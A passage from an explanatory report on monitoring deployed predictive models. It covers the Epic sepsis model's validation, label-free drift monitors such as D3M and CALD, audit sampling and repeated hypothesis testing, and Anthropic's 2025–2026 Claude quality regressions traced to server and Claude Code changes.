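| 0.53 | Tuttle and colleagues, per prediction with muting | Does it still do so if each alert silences further alerts for eight hours? |

The most important improvement, shown in the second row, is that version 2 kept most of its accuracy when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Dutta and colleagues also found little or no decline when they excluded scores from after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. However, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the cut-off was lactate orders. That result is hard to interpret because a measure of the model's precision rose at the same time, so this cut-off may have changed which patients the comparison included.

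Hospitals needed different alert thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. Catching 60% required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At those thresholds, a patient with a score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at the other three. Positive predictive value also varied, from 13% at Michigan to 26% at Oregon.

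Even the 60% figure leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour unless routine blood count results are available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

Part of the difference between hospitals comes from how easy it is to tell their high-risk patients from their low-risk ones. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, and half of its visits lasted about five hours or less. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Most of them were at low risk, and a model can score well by ranking them below the seriously ill. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department,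 and the lower figure is more useful to a doctor on a ward.

Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions of sepsis to the same patients and the same scores. Sepsis-3, which researchers often use, requires a suspected infection and a measurable decline in organ function. Under this definition, 5,832 visits involved sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.89. SEP-1, the basis for official reports on hospital quality, combines general signs of inflammation with organ failure. It covered 2,366 visits, and the AUROC was 0.94. The Adult Sepsis Event definition, which public health officials use to track sepsis, requires sustained antibiotic treatment and organ failure. It covered 3,881 visits, and the AUROC was 0.85.

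The model had its best AUROC, 0.94, under the SEP-1 definition, but its alerts were less reliable under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3. Positive predictive value was about 7% for SEP-1 and 11% for Sepsis-3, because fewer than half as many patients met the SEP-1 criteria. A hospital that wanted to improve its official quality reports could reasonably choose the model for its AUROC, but its nurses would still find that most alerts were false.

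The two main Tufts figures differ because of how Tuttle and colleagues counted. For the hospitalisation figure, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest score of the whole stay. This makes the model look better in two ways. Half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm. Patients with sepsis typically stayed for almost a week, but any false alarms more than eight hours before onset were not counted.

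For the prediction figure, the researchers went through each stay hour by hour, taking the highest score from the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis followed in the next eight. This is closer to what a nurse experiences, and it produced 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six in the hospitalisation analysis. Muting made the results worse because an early false alert could silence a later, correct one.

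Other hospitals had better results than Tufts when they scored individual predictions. The AUROC was 0.84 at Mass General Brigham and between 0.75 and 0.85 at the four health systems. One likely reason is that Tufts used Epic's general model without retraining it. The Tufts team also scored each hour of the stay separately and averaged the results, so it compared patients only with others who had been in hospital equally long. This is probably a harder test.

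### When a useful alert counts as a mistake

All of these measures are calculated from a record of who developed sepsis, and a successful alert can change that record by prompting treatment that prevents sepsis. Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will develop sepsis unless someone treats them early. It flags 200 patients, including 70 of the 100. If nobody sees the flags, the model's measured sensitivity is 70 ÷ 100, or 70%, and its positive predictive value is 70 ÷ 200, or 35%.

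Now suppose that doctors see the alerts and treat all 200 flagged patients, which prevents sepsis in 40 of the 70.

| | Scores hidden: sepsis | Scores hidden: no sepsis | Scores shown: sepsis | Scores shown: no sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 130 | 30 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 770 | 30 | 770 |

The alerts spared 40 people a dangerous illness, and each of them now counts as a false alarm. Measured sensitivity drops to 30 ÷ 60, or 50%, and positive predictive value to 30 ÷ 200, or 15%, although the model made the same predictions. If treatment had prevented all 70 cases, both figures would be zero. A hospital that relied on these figures might switch off a program that was saving lives.

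Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction, which starts from an estimate of how many cases the alerts prevented. In the example, treatment lowered the risk among flagged patients from 35% to 15%, or by 20 percentage points. Flagged patients were a fifth of the total, so the alerts reduced the overall rate of sepsis by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Adding the prevented cases back gives the original values:

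positive predictive value = 0.15 + 0.04 ÷ 0.2 = 0.35

sensitivity = 1 − 0.03 ÷ (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.70

Here 0.03 is the share of all patients who developed sepsis without an alert, and 0.06 is the share who developed it with or without one. A real hospital does not know the 20-percentage-point figure. It has to estimate the effect of treatment from patients whom doctors chose to treat, and nobody can verify that the estimate accounts for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. The method worked well in simulations, but so far it handles only one prediction per patient, while Epic's model may produce hundreds.

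An alert can also affect whether a patient is counted as having sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected only if a doctor orders both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient may be recorded as a sepsis case and the alert counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results for version 2. They were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates stayed close to their past levels after the new model was introduced. But rates could also have stayed steady if some alerts prevented sepsis while others added patients to the count. The silent test at Mass General Brigham is better evidence that version 2 really improved, because the alerts could not have influenced outcomes there.

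Prevention does not explain version 1's poor results in 2021 either. According to Kamran and colleagues, the earlier Michigan study excluded the hospitalisations in which the program could have sent alerts.

These effects make it risky to monitor a medical model by its accuracy alone. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that rations radiotherapy for dying patients by predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the shortest predicted survival, so they don't get radiotherapy, although their tumours would respond best to it. They die sooner, as predicted, and the model's AUROC rises. The paper also proves, for a simplified case, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it cannot have improved any decisions, because if it had changed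 what happened to patients, its original probabilities would no longer be right.

### What hospitals can do

Thresholds and accuracy vary so much that a hospital needs at least to test the model on its own patients, but this is hard to do. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study recorded only 19 SEP-1 cases in five and a half months, and a hospital that size would need years of data for a precise estimate. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, add that patients, treatments and record-keeping change over time, so a hospital has to repeat the test. Local testing also does not settle what counts as sepsis.

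Silent testing works best before a hospital starts using the alerts, as at Mass General Brigham and Tufts. Even then, doctors treat the patients they are worried about, so their orders can still influence the scores. A silent test also cannot show how staff will respond to alerts. Once a hospital depends on the model, silent testing becomes much harder. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions silently at the same time, but the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care, so only version 1 ran in the background. A hospital could instead hide the scores of a few randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues warn that this may put those patients at risk if the alerts have become part of normal care.

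Using several definitions shows how much a result depends on which one is used, and a hospital can then give most weight to the one that fits its purpose. However, Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event both require a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised does not count as a case. If the model flags such a patient and the staff ignore the alert, it counts as a false alarm. Physicians could find some of these patients by reading the full medical records, but that is slow and expensive. Methods that estimate a model's accuracy without outcome records would not help much either, because somebody must still decide what the model should be predicting.

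Scoring only before treatment is the best protection against leakage, and it exposed the weakness of version 1. But an order is only a proxy for what a doctor suspects. Some doctors order a lactate test as a precaution, and others suspect sepsis for a while before they order anything. The method also doesn't count an alert as useful if it arrives after the first test, even when it leads a hesitant doctor to start antibiotics.

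A randomised trial can capture that kind of benefit. In a trial at MetroHealth, emergency department staff saw the program's warnings for some patients but not for others. Patients in the group with visible warnings received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. Days alive and out of hospital can be counted without agreeing on what sepsis is, and a prevented case counts in the program's favour. The trial was published before Epic released version 2, so it must have tested version 1, whose predictions before treatment were no better than chance at Michigan. The warnings may have led doctors who already suspected sepsis to act faster, or the model may have worked better at MetroHealth than at Michigan. Another study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found that version 1 did not speed up antibiotics. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether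 version 2's alerts save lives.

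## Medical and image models: detecting failure without the right answers

Doctors disagree about what counts as sepsis, but for many medical models the right answers are agreed on and are just slow or expensive to get. A pathologist can tell whether a slide of lymph node tissue contains cancer, but hospitals use models to read slides partly to save pathologists' time. A hospital that predicts which patients will die within 14 days has to wait two weeks to score each prediction. Most of these models are also too complex for people to understand by inspecting them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

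Researchers have therefore built monitors that need only a model's inputs and outputs, which a hospital has straight away. Some can detect a real failure from a few dozen cases. But they all rely on assumptions that a hospital cannot check without some right answers.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The simplest monitors check whether the inputs have changed. One kind trains a second program to tell old cases from new ones. If the program does better than chance on cases it wasn't trained on, the old and new cases differ. Another kind measures a statistical distance between the two sets of cases, then repeatedly shuffles all the cases into two random sets to see how large a distance chance alone produces. To keep false alarms to 5%, the monitor raises an alarm only if the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

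A shift in a model's inputs may do no harm. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested 16 monitoring methods on 14 shifts, and counted a shift as harmful if the model's accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. One widely used distance test raised an alarm every time on five of the seven harmless shifts. In one of those five, which involved data on adults' incomes, the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

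The same kind of monitor can also miss real damage. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) describes an experiment with models that process wireless signals, in which a monitor of input changes flagged 43% of the batches from one harmless shift but only 13% of those from a severely damaging one. Sometimes the test is too weak to detect that the inputs have changed. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reran a standard set of experiments in which the mix of categories changes, for instance because one category disappears. With 1,000 new cases, the best test detected 60% of these changes in images of handwritten digits and 27% in small colour photographs.

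More cases would help with that, but not when the right answers change and the inputs stay the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a new clinical guideline, which can change the correct label for a patient even if the test results are the same. Engineers call this concept shift. The model's accuracy may fall sharply, and a test that compares inputs can't detect the change.

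### Estimating accuracy from confidence

An image model usually attaches a confidence to each answer, such as a 95% chance that a mole is harmless. If the model is well calibrated, these confidences are enough to estimate its accuracy. Suppose a hospital's model classifies 10,000 images, 8,000 at 95% confidence and 2,000 at 60%. It should get about 7,600 of the first group and 1,200 of the second right, or 88% overall. If the hospital then changes its scanner and the model gives 5,000 answers at each confidence level, the estimate falls to (4,750 + 3,000) ÷ 10,000, or 77.5%, so the hospital has a warning before anyone labels an image.

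The drop shows up in the estimate only because the new scanner made the model less confident. If a new guideline changes which answers are right, the images and the model's confidence stay the same, so the estimate stays at 88% no matter how many answers are now wrong.

Calibration can also decay slowly. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their probabilities drifted away from the actual rates of kidney injury. An estimate based on those probabilities would have drifted too.

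Neural networks also tend to be overconfident from the start, so researchers first adjust the confidences using old cases with known answers. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use a threshold in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. If a model got 880 of 1,000 old images right, they find the confidence level that exactly 880 of those images exceed, say 70%. If only 790 of the next 1,000 images exceed 70%, they estimate that accuracy has fallen to 79%. On naturally occurring shifts in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best version of this method was off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 for averaging the adjusted confidences. When the new images showed kinds of animal or object that were missing from the training data, the average error rose to between 6.6 and 18.3 points, depending on the dataset. A hospital might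 face a similar problem if its patients start to have conditions the model wasn't trained on.

Medical images add another difficulty, because the diseases that matter most are often rare. A model trained mostly on harmless lesions tends to be overconfident about those and underconfident about the rare ones, so adjusting its confidence by the same rule for every answer can correct the average while making both groups worse. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust confidence separately for each category and combine several measures of it. They tested the method on photographs of everyday objects, on skin lesions from seven outside collections, and on MRI scans of the heart, prostate and brain. For brain lesions, they trained a model on 88 scans from one scanner and tested it on 565 scans from 12 others.

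Their method estimated accuracy fairly well. Across the three tasks that classified whole images, its average error was 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. But its estimates of sensitivity were off by 15.8 points on average, and those of positive predictive value by 24.1. A hospital that wants to know how many cancers its model misses would therefore learn little from the sensitivity estimate. Li and colleagues designed the method for changes in equipment, and advise users to check that the patient population and the meaning of the labels have not changed. For more severe changes, they recommend labelling a small sample to check the estimate.

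### Why no method can always work

Suppose two hospitals give the same model the same 10,000 images of skin lesions and get the same answers with the same confidences. At the first hospital 8,800 of the answers are right, but at the second only 8,000 are, because it has adopted a guideline that reclassifies one kind of borderline lesion. A monitor that uses only images and outputs has the same data at both hospitals, so it must produce the same accuracy estimate for both. If it estimates 88%, it is 8 points too high at the second hospital, and neither a better calculation nor more unlabelled images would correct the error.

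Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this argument. Even with perfect knowledge of the old cases, their right answers and the new inputs, nobody can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new cases without an assumption about the shift that determines the new right answers. If two models differ only in how they classify one kind of lesion, knowing the accuracy of both would reveal how that lesion should be classified. Estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary model is therefore as hard as finding the right answers. Shai Ben-David and colleagues had already shown in 2010 that, without such assumptions, old labelled cases and new unlabelled ones are not enough to build the best possible model for the new cases.

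Estimating accuracy without the right answers can be easy under the right assumption. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients under 50 and 75% of older ones, and the share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%. If nothing has changed within each age group, accuracy falls from 91% to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 75%, or 83%. This calculation, called reweighting, gives the wrong figure if the link between patients' characteristics and the right answers has also changed.

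Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how much a performance estimate depends on choosing the right assumption about what has changed. They use a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because people are listening less, which means more of them will leave, or because a software fault has replaced some users' activity with zeros, which doesn't affect their plans. The researchers compared reweighting with a method that matches new records to old ones and uses the old answers, assuming that only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

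| What had really happened | Assume no change | Reweighting | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users were less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault set half of the users' activity to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held. When both changes happened together, assuming that performance hadn't changed was more accurate than using the methods. Leest and colleagues recommend recording faults in the software that prepares the data, so that engineers know which change has occurred. That is sensible, and a hospital could also record missing laboratory results, but software logs don't record changes in what counts as the right diagnosis.

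The proof rules out a method that works on every data shift, but only experiments can show how well a monitor works on the shifts hospitals commonly encounter.

### D3M: looking for disagreement

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* describes a monitor called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well, and D3M uses the disagreement among them. They tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on cases the training data doesn't settle, where any one of them is more likely to be wrong.

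During training, engineers build a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single set. The model's answer is the average over this range.

The calibration stage measures how much disagreement is normal. D3M takes a small batch of old cases that it did not train on and draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers from the plausible range. It calculates the share of cases on which each set differs from the official answers, and keeps the largest of the 5,000 shares. It does this for 1,000 batches, which gives 1,000 values.

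After deployment, D3M makes the same calculation on a batch of new cases. If 900 of the 1,000 values on the list are below 24% and the new batch has a value of 31%, D3M raises an alarm. With this threshold, about 10% of batches will set off a false alarm when nothing has changed. The hospital does not have to keep the training data for this, which helps when the data consists of patients' records.

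The researchers proved two guarantees for an idealised version of D3M that chooses between two answers. With enough training data, harmless shifts cause false alarms at close to the chosen rate. With enough new cases, the monitor will probably detect a harmful shift if the greatest possible disagreement is higher on the new cases than on the old ones. If it isn't, the detection rate is about as low as the false alarm rate, however many cases the hospital collects. This is more likely when the original model was poor, so the guarantee is weakest for the models that most need monitoring. The proofs also assume that the right answer for a given input never changes, so they don't cover the new guideline.

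The main experiments used three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The heart disease experiment trained a model on data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, then ran it on data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. The photograph experiment ran a model on a newly collected version of a standard test set. The cancer experiment ran a model on lymph node slides from a different hospital, where staining and imaging differ. The table shows how often each monitor detected the shift.

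| Monitor and number of new cases | Heart disease | Photographs | Lymph node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M, 10 cases | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| D3M, 50 cases | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| D3M, 200 cases | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Detectron, 50 cases | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Program that tells old cases from new, 50 cases | 98% | 4% | 59% |

Detectron, an earlier monitor that also uses disagreement, did better than D3M on two of the three datasets when each was given 50 cases, but it needs the original training data and has to train new models at every check. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) found a mathematical flaw in how such monitors search for disagreement when there are more than two possible answers. Correcting it improved detection on the heart disease data.

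The figures for D3M are probably optimistic. The researchers chose its settings partly by how often it detected the harmful shift, but a hospital has no examples of a failure that hasn't happened yet. They also left out any run with a false alarm rate of 10% or more on old data, and kept going until ten runs had passed. A hospital could apply the same check before relying on the monitor, but with 50 heart patients, the detection rate among runs that passed still had a standard deviation of 33 points. Two hospitals that followed the same instructions could therefore end up with very different monitors. The researchers acknowledge that D3M is noisy and sensitive to its settings.

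The researchers also tested D3M on the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. The model's performance hardly changed over the following years, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with other monitors. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added growing numbers of patients over 85, whose death rate was more than nine times as high. Performance fell, and every monitor raised an alarm, including those that only compare inputs. The results over time are therefore better evidence for D3M. For this task, though, a hospital could count the deaths after two weeks, so D3M could give it at most a two-week head start.

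### A stronger monitor with the same blind spot

Nguyen, the first author of the D3M paper, and colleagues published a successor, CALD, in November 2026. It monitors models pre-trained on millions of artificial tables, which can make predictions about a new table, such as a set of patient records, without further training.

CALD keeps a small set of old cases with known answers. When a new batch arrives, it copies the model and briefly retrains the last part of the copy to get the old cases right while contradicting the original model's answers on the new ones. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these goals conflict, and the copy's error on the old cases stays high. If the new cases are very different, the copy can reverse the answers on them without losing accuracy on the old ones. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the error on the old cases is unusually low.

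Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD with two such models on the 14 shifts described earlier. With the better model for each shift, CALD detected at least 99% of batches for six of the seven harmful shifts, and 71% for the heart disease data. Which model was better varied by shift, and the gap could be large. On the lymph node slides, CALD detected every batch with one model and 19% with the other.

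False alarms were a bigger weakness. Two of the other methods raised fewer on average, although they missed many more harmful batches than CALD did with the stronger of its two models. On some harmless shifts, CALD raised an alarm almost every time. When the task was to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital, it raised an alarm on at least 92% of batches with either model, even though accuracy had risen by 2.3 points. It raised an alarm on at least 98% of batches of data from a bank's marketing campaign, where accuracy had fallen by 4.4 points, just under the limit for a harmful shift.

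The paper proves that some false alarms are unavoidable. A monitor of this type reacts to changes anywhere in the mix of cases, including those that don't affect the model's accuracy. It can raise an alarm when patients move from one group that the model handles well to another that it also handles well. Nguyen and colleagues consider the remaining false alarms the "realistic ceiling" for such a monitor without right answers. They also exclude changes in the right answers themselves. Their proof that CALD detects harmful shifts covers only extreme ones, and its main condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it.

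### Labelling a random sample

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by choosing some cases at random and asking experts for the right answers. If 352 of 400 audited answers are right, accuracy is 88%, and the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 400) = 0.032

or about 3 points either way. At the imaginary hospital with the new guideline, the audit would give a figure close to 80%, with a margin of about 4 points. It doesn't matter whether the scanner, the patients or the guideline has changed. The sample must be random and the experts must apply the current standard correctly, which is harder where they disagree, as they do about sepsis.

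Audits compare well with estimates that need no labels. For a model that is 88% accurate, an audit of 400 cases would misjudge the accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points on average. An audit of about 70 cases would match the average error of 3.1 points in Li and colleagues' estimates, although the comparison is rough because the accuracy of their models varied. Checking ten patients with a confirmed disease would estimate a model's sensitivity with an average error of about 10 points, compared with 15.8 points for Li and colleagues' estimates.

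However, finding those ten patients can take a lot of work. If 5% of cases involve the disease, a random sample of 400 contains about 20 of them, and a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 points. A hospital can narrow that margin by auditing a larger share of the cases that the model flagged or was unsure about, as long as it then weights each group by its share of all cases. Without the weights, the difficult cases would make the model look worse than it is.

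The main objection to audits is their cost. At five minutes a slide, a pathologist would need 33 hours to label 400 slides, and detecting a small drop in performance takes many more slides. If the right answer depends on a future outcome, the audit also has to wait for it. Label-free monitors can check every batch immediately, so a hospital could use their alarms to decide when to pay for an extra audit. It should still carry out some audits on a fixed schedule, because a change in guidelines may never set off an alarm.

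### Testing every week

Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals treat monitoring as formal hypothesis testing. They would use separate tests for a change in the inputs, a change in the link between inputs and answers, and a drop in performance. Before testing performance, the hospital must decide how large a drop it can tolerate and how often it will accept a false alarm. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the drop is within the limit:

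accuracy before − accuracy now ≤ tolerance

The hospital assumes that accuracy has not dropped by more than it tolerates, and rejects this assumption only if the audit results would be very unlikely were it true. Suppose accuracy was 88% at release and the hospital tolerates a drop of 3 points, to 85%. With 400 audited cases and a false alarm rate of at most 5%, it should raise an alarm if measured accuracy is below about 82%. A result of 84% is below the 85% limit, but chance could easily explain it.

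This makes the decision less arbitrary, but the tests for performance and for the link between inputs and answers still need cases labelled with the right answers. Dolin and colleagues list the shortage of labels as an open problem.

Repeating a test also raises the chance of at least one false alarm. If accuracy is exactly at the tolerated limit and the hospital audits a fresh sample every week, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. D3M, at the 10% false-alarm rate set in its main experiments, would produce about five false alarms a year if a hospital ran it weekly and nothing changed. Staff who investigate several of these and find nothing may start to ignore the monitor.

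The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the 52 tests, so each one has a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. The hospital then raises an alarm only if measured accuracy is below about 79%. If true accuracy falls to 80%, the uncorrected test has about an 83% chance of detecting the drop in any given week, while the corrected test has about a one-in-three chance. Over four weekly audits, the corrected test has about an 80% chance of raising at least one alarm, so the correction mostly delays detection.

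Other methods use the data more efficiently. A CUSUM chart, which factories have long used for quality control, adds up the shortfalls from week to week, so a small but persistent drop eventually triggers an alarm. Dolin and colleagues also point to procedures that limit the share of alarms that are false when a hospital runs many monitors at once, for example one for each group of patients.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines repeated testing with a small number of labels. The method fills in the missing answers with a model's predictions and uses the labelled cases to correct the bias. For example, the confidences might imply 88% accuracy across all 10,000 cases. On a random labelled sample, they might imply 87% when the true figure is 81%. The confidences are therefore 6 points too high, and the corrected estimate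 for all the cases is 82%. The method's error limits are "anytime-valid", meaning that the overall chance of a false alarm stays below the chosen rate however often the hospital looks at the results. Monitors that use no labels can guarantee a limit on false alarms only by assuming that the model is still well calibrated, which is one of the things a hospital would want the monitor to check.

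## Claude in 2025 and 2026: quality losses that users noticed first

Auditing a random sample of answers is much harder for a chatbot than for a medical image model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, restricts when its engineers may read users' conversations, and many requests have no single right answer. In August 2025, and again in March 2026, Claude's answers got worse for some users, who noticed before Anthropic's tests detected the problem. Both times, the causes were in the ordinary software around the model, not in the model's weights. Engineers can read that software line by line, but they could not tell from it how a change would affect Claude's answers.

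### Three faults on the servers

Claude runs on three kinds of chip, and customers reach it through Anthropic's, Amazon's or Google's services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

On 5 August, Anthropic's software began sending some requests for Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, to the wrong servers. These servers were set up for a coming feature that would let the model take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and they gave worse answers to short requests. About 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic among its servers made the problem much more common, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some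 people had a long run of bad answers while others had none. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

The other two faults affected how Claude chose its words. A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random from the likely ones. On 25 August, engineers misconfigured the servers that use Google's TPU chips. A feature meant to speed up the calculation then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. A few people who asked questions in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

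The last fault could instead remove the most likely token. Suppose the model is completing "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 97%. If the software drops "Paris" before choosing a token, it has to choose one of the tokens that share the remaining 3%.

This could happen because the model is too large for one chip, so the software has to compare probabilities stored across many chips. The compiler, which translates engineers' code into chip instructions, had converted some of these calculations to a more precise number format. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008, a calculation that keeps four decimal places ranks the first token higher, but one that keeps two treats them as equal. When different steps ranked tokens differently, the software sometimes dropped the most likely one.

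Engineers had noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the underlying precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. That method sometimes gave completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the chips were processing together and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

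### Three changes to Claude Code

The servers worked normally in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces that year's decline in quality to three changes across Claude Code and two related products.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort" from high to medium. This setting influences how much text Claude writes to work through a problem before it acts. At high effort, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Users could change the setting back, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April, after users said they would rather have better answers and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

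On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make returning to an old conversation cheaper. Claude Code normally sends the model the session history at every turn, including the earlier reasoning, so that Claude can see why it did what it did. The servers keep a temporary copy to avoid processing the same text again, and delete it after a period of inactivity. If a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to remove the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept removing reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session.

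With this bug, Claude could correctly trace an error to one file rather than another and edit it, but if the user then went to lunch, Claude would afterwards see the edit and not the reason for it. It might then start changing the other file, and a few turns later lose track of why it had done that too. Users complained that Claude was forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage limits, because the servers had to process the altered history again. Engineers fixed it on 10 April.

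The last change came on 16 April with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives before a user's messages. The line limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Together with other changes to the prompt, this reduced the quality of Claude's code, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

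| Fault or change | Began | Fixed or withdrawn | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | 30 |
| Unlikely tokens given high probabilities | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Likeliest token dropped | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | 9 to 18 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning erased | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
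| Length limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

### Why Anthropic's checks missed them

In 2025, Anthropic ran evaluations, had engineers try out changes by hand, and released new software to a small "canary" group first. The company later concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Evaluations showed little of the quality loss, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a corrupted token breaks a line of code, Claude may run the program, read the error message and correct the line. An evaluation that checks only whether the finished program works will record a pass, even though a user would have seen the nonsense and waited longer for the result.

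Answers to ordinary questions can also be hard to score. *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, by Murphy and Underwood, gives the example of a stored question about how many legs humans have, with the expected answer "two". A better model might add that some people have one leg or none, and an automatic comparison would flag this as a deviation.

The complaints were also confusing, because each fault produced different symptoms on different machines. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic. Its privacy rules made the faults harder to investigate, because engineers had limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

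In 2026 the main problem was that neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' own use of Claude Code matched how customers used it. Many employees had a version for trying out new features. An experiment on the company's internal servers made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. A separate change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The faulty code had already passed human and automated code review and several kinds of automated test.

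Leaving a session idle for more than an hour was ordinary use for some customers, though Anthropic called it a corner case. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 such sessions open at the time, and estimated that he spent more time working in old sessions than in new ones.

Lowering the default effort was a different sort of mistake, because Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results. The company thought the gain in speed was worth it. A more sensitive evaluation would have measured the loss more precisely but could not have shown how much users minded.

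### How many tasks it takes to detect a small drop

Even a good evaluation may be too small. Suppose Claude completes 80% of a set of programming tasks and a change lowers this to 77%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If the tester gives each version its own set of tasks, the number needed for each is

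n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.3371 ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,900 tasks.

Suppose a fault hits 0.8% of requests, as the misrouting did at first, and half of those turn from a pass into a fail. The average pass rate drops by 0.4 points, to 79.6%. Because the formula divides by the square of the drop, the tester needs about 158,000 tasks for each version. Few evaluations come close to that size. The tasks would also have to run on the same mix of servers as customers' requests, because an evaluation run only on correctly configured machines would miss the fault.

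Running the same tasks on both versions reduces the number of tasks needed to compare them, because differences in difficulty cancel out and only the tasks on which the results differ affect the comparison. Miller (2024), then at Anthropic, recommended this method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, nine months before the first of the faults.

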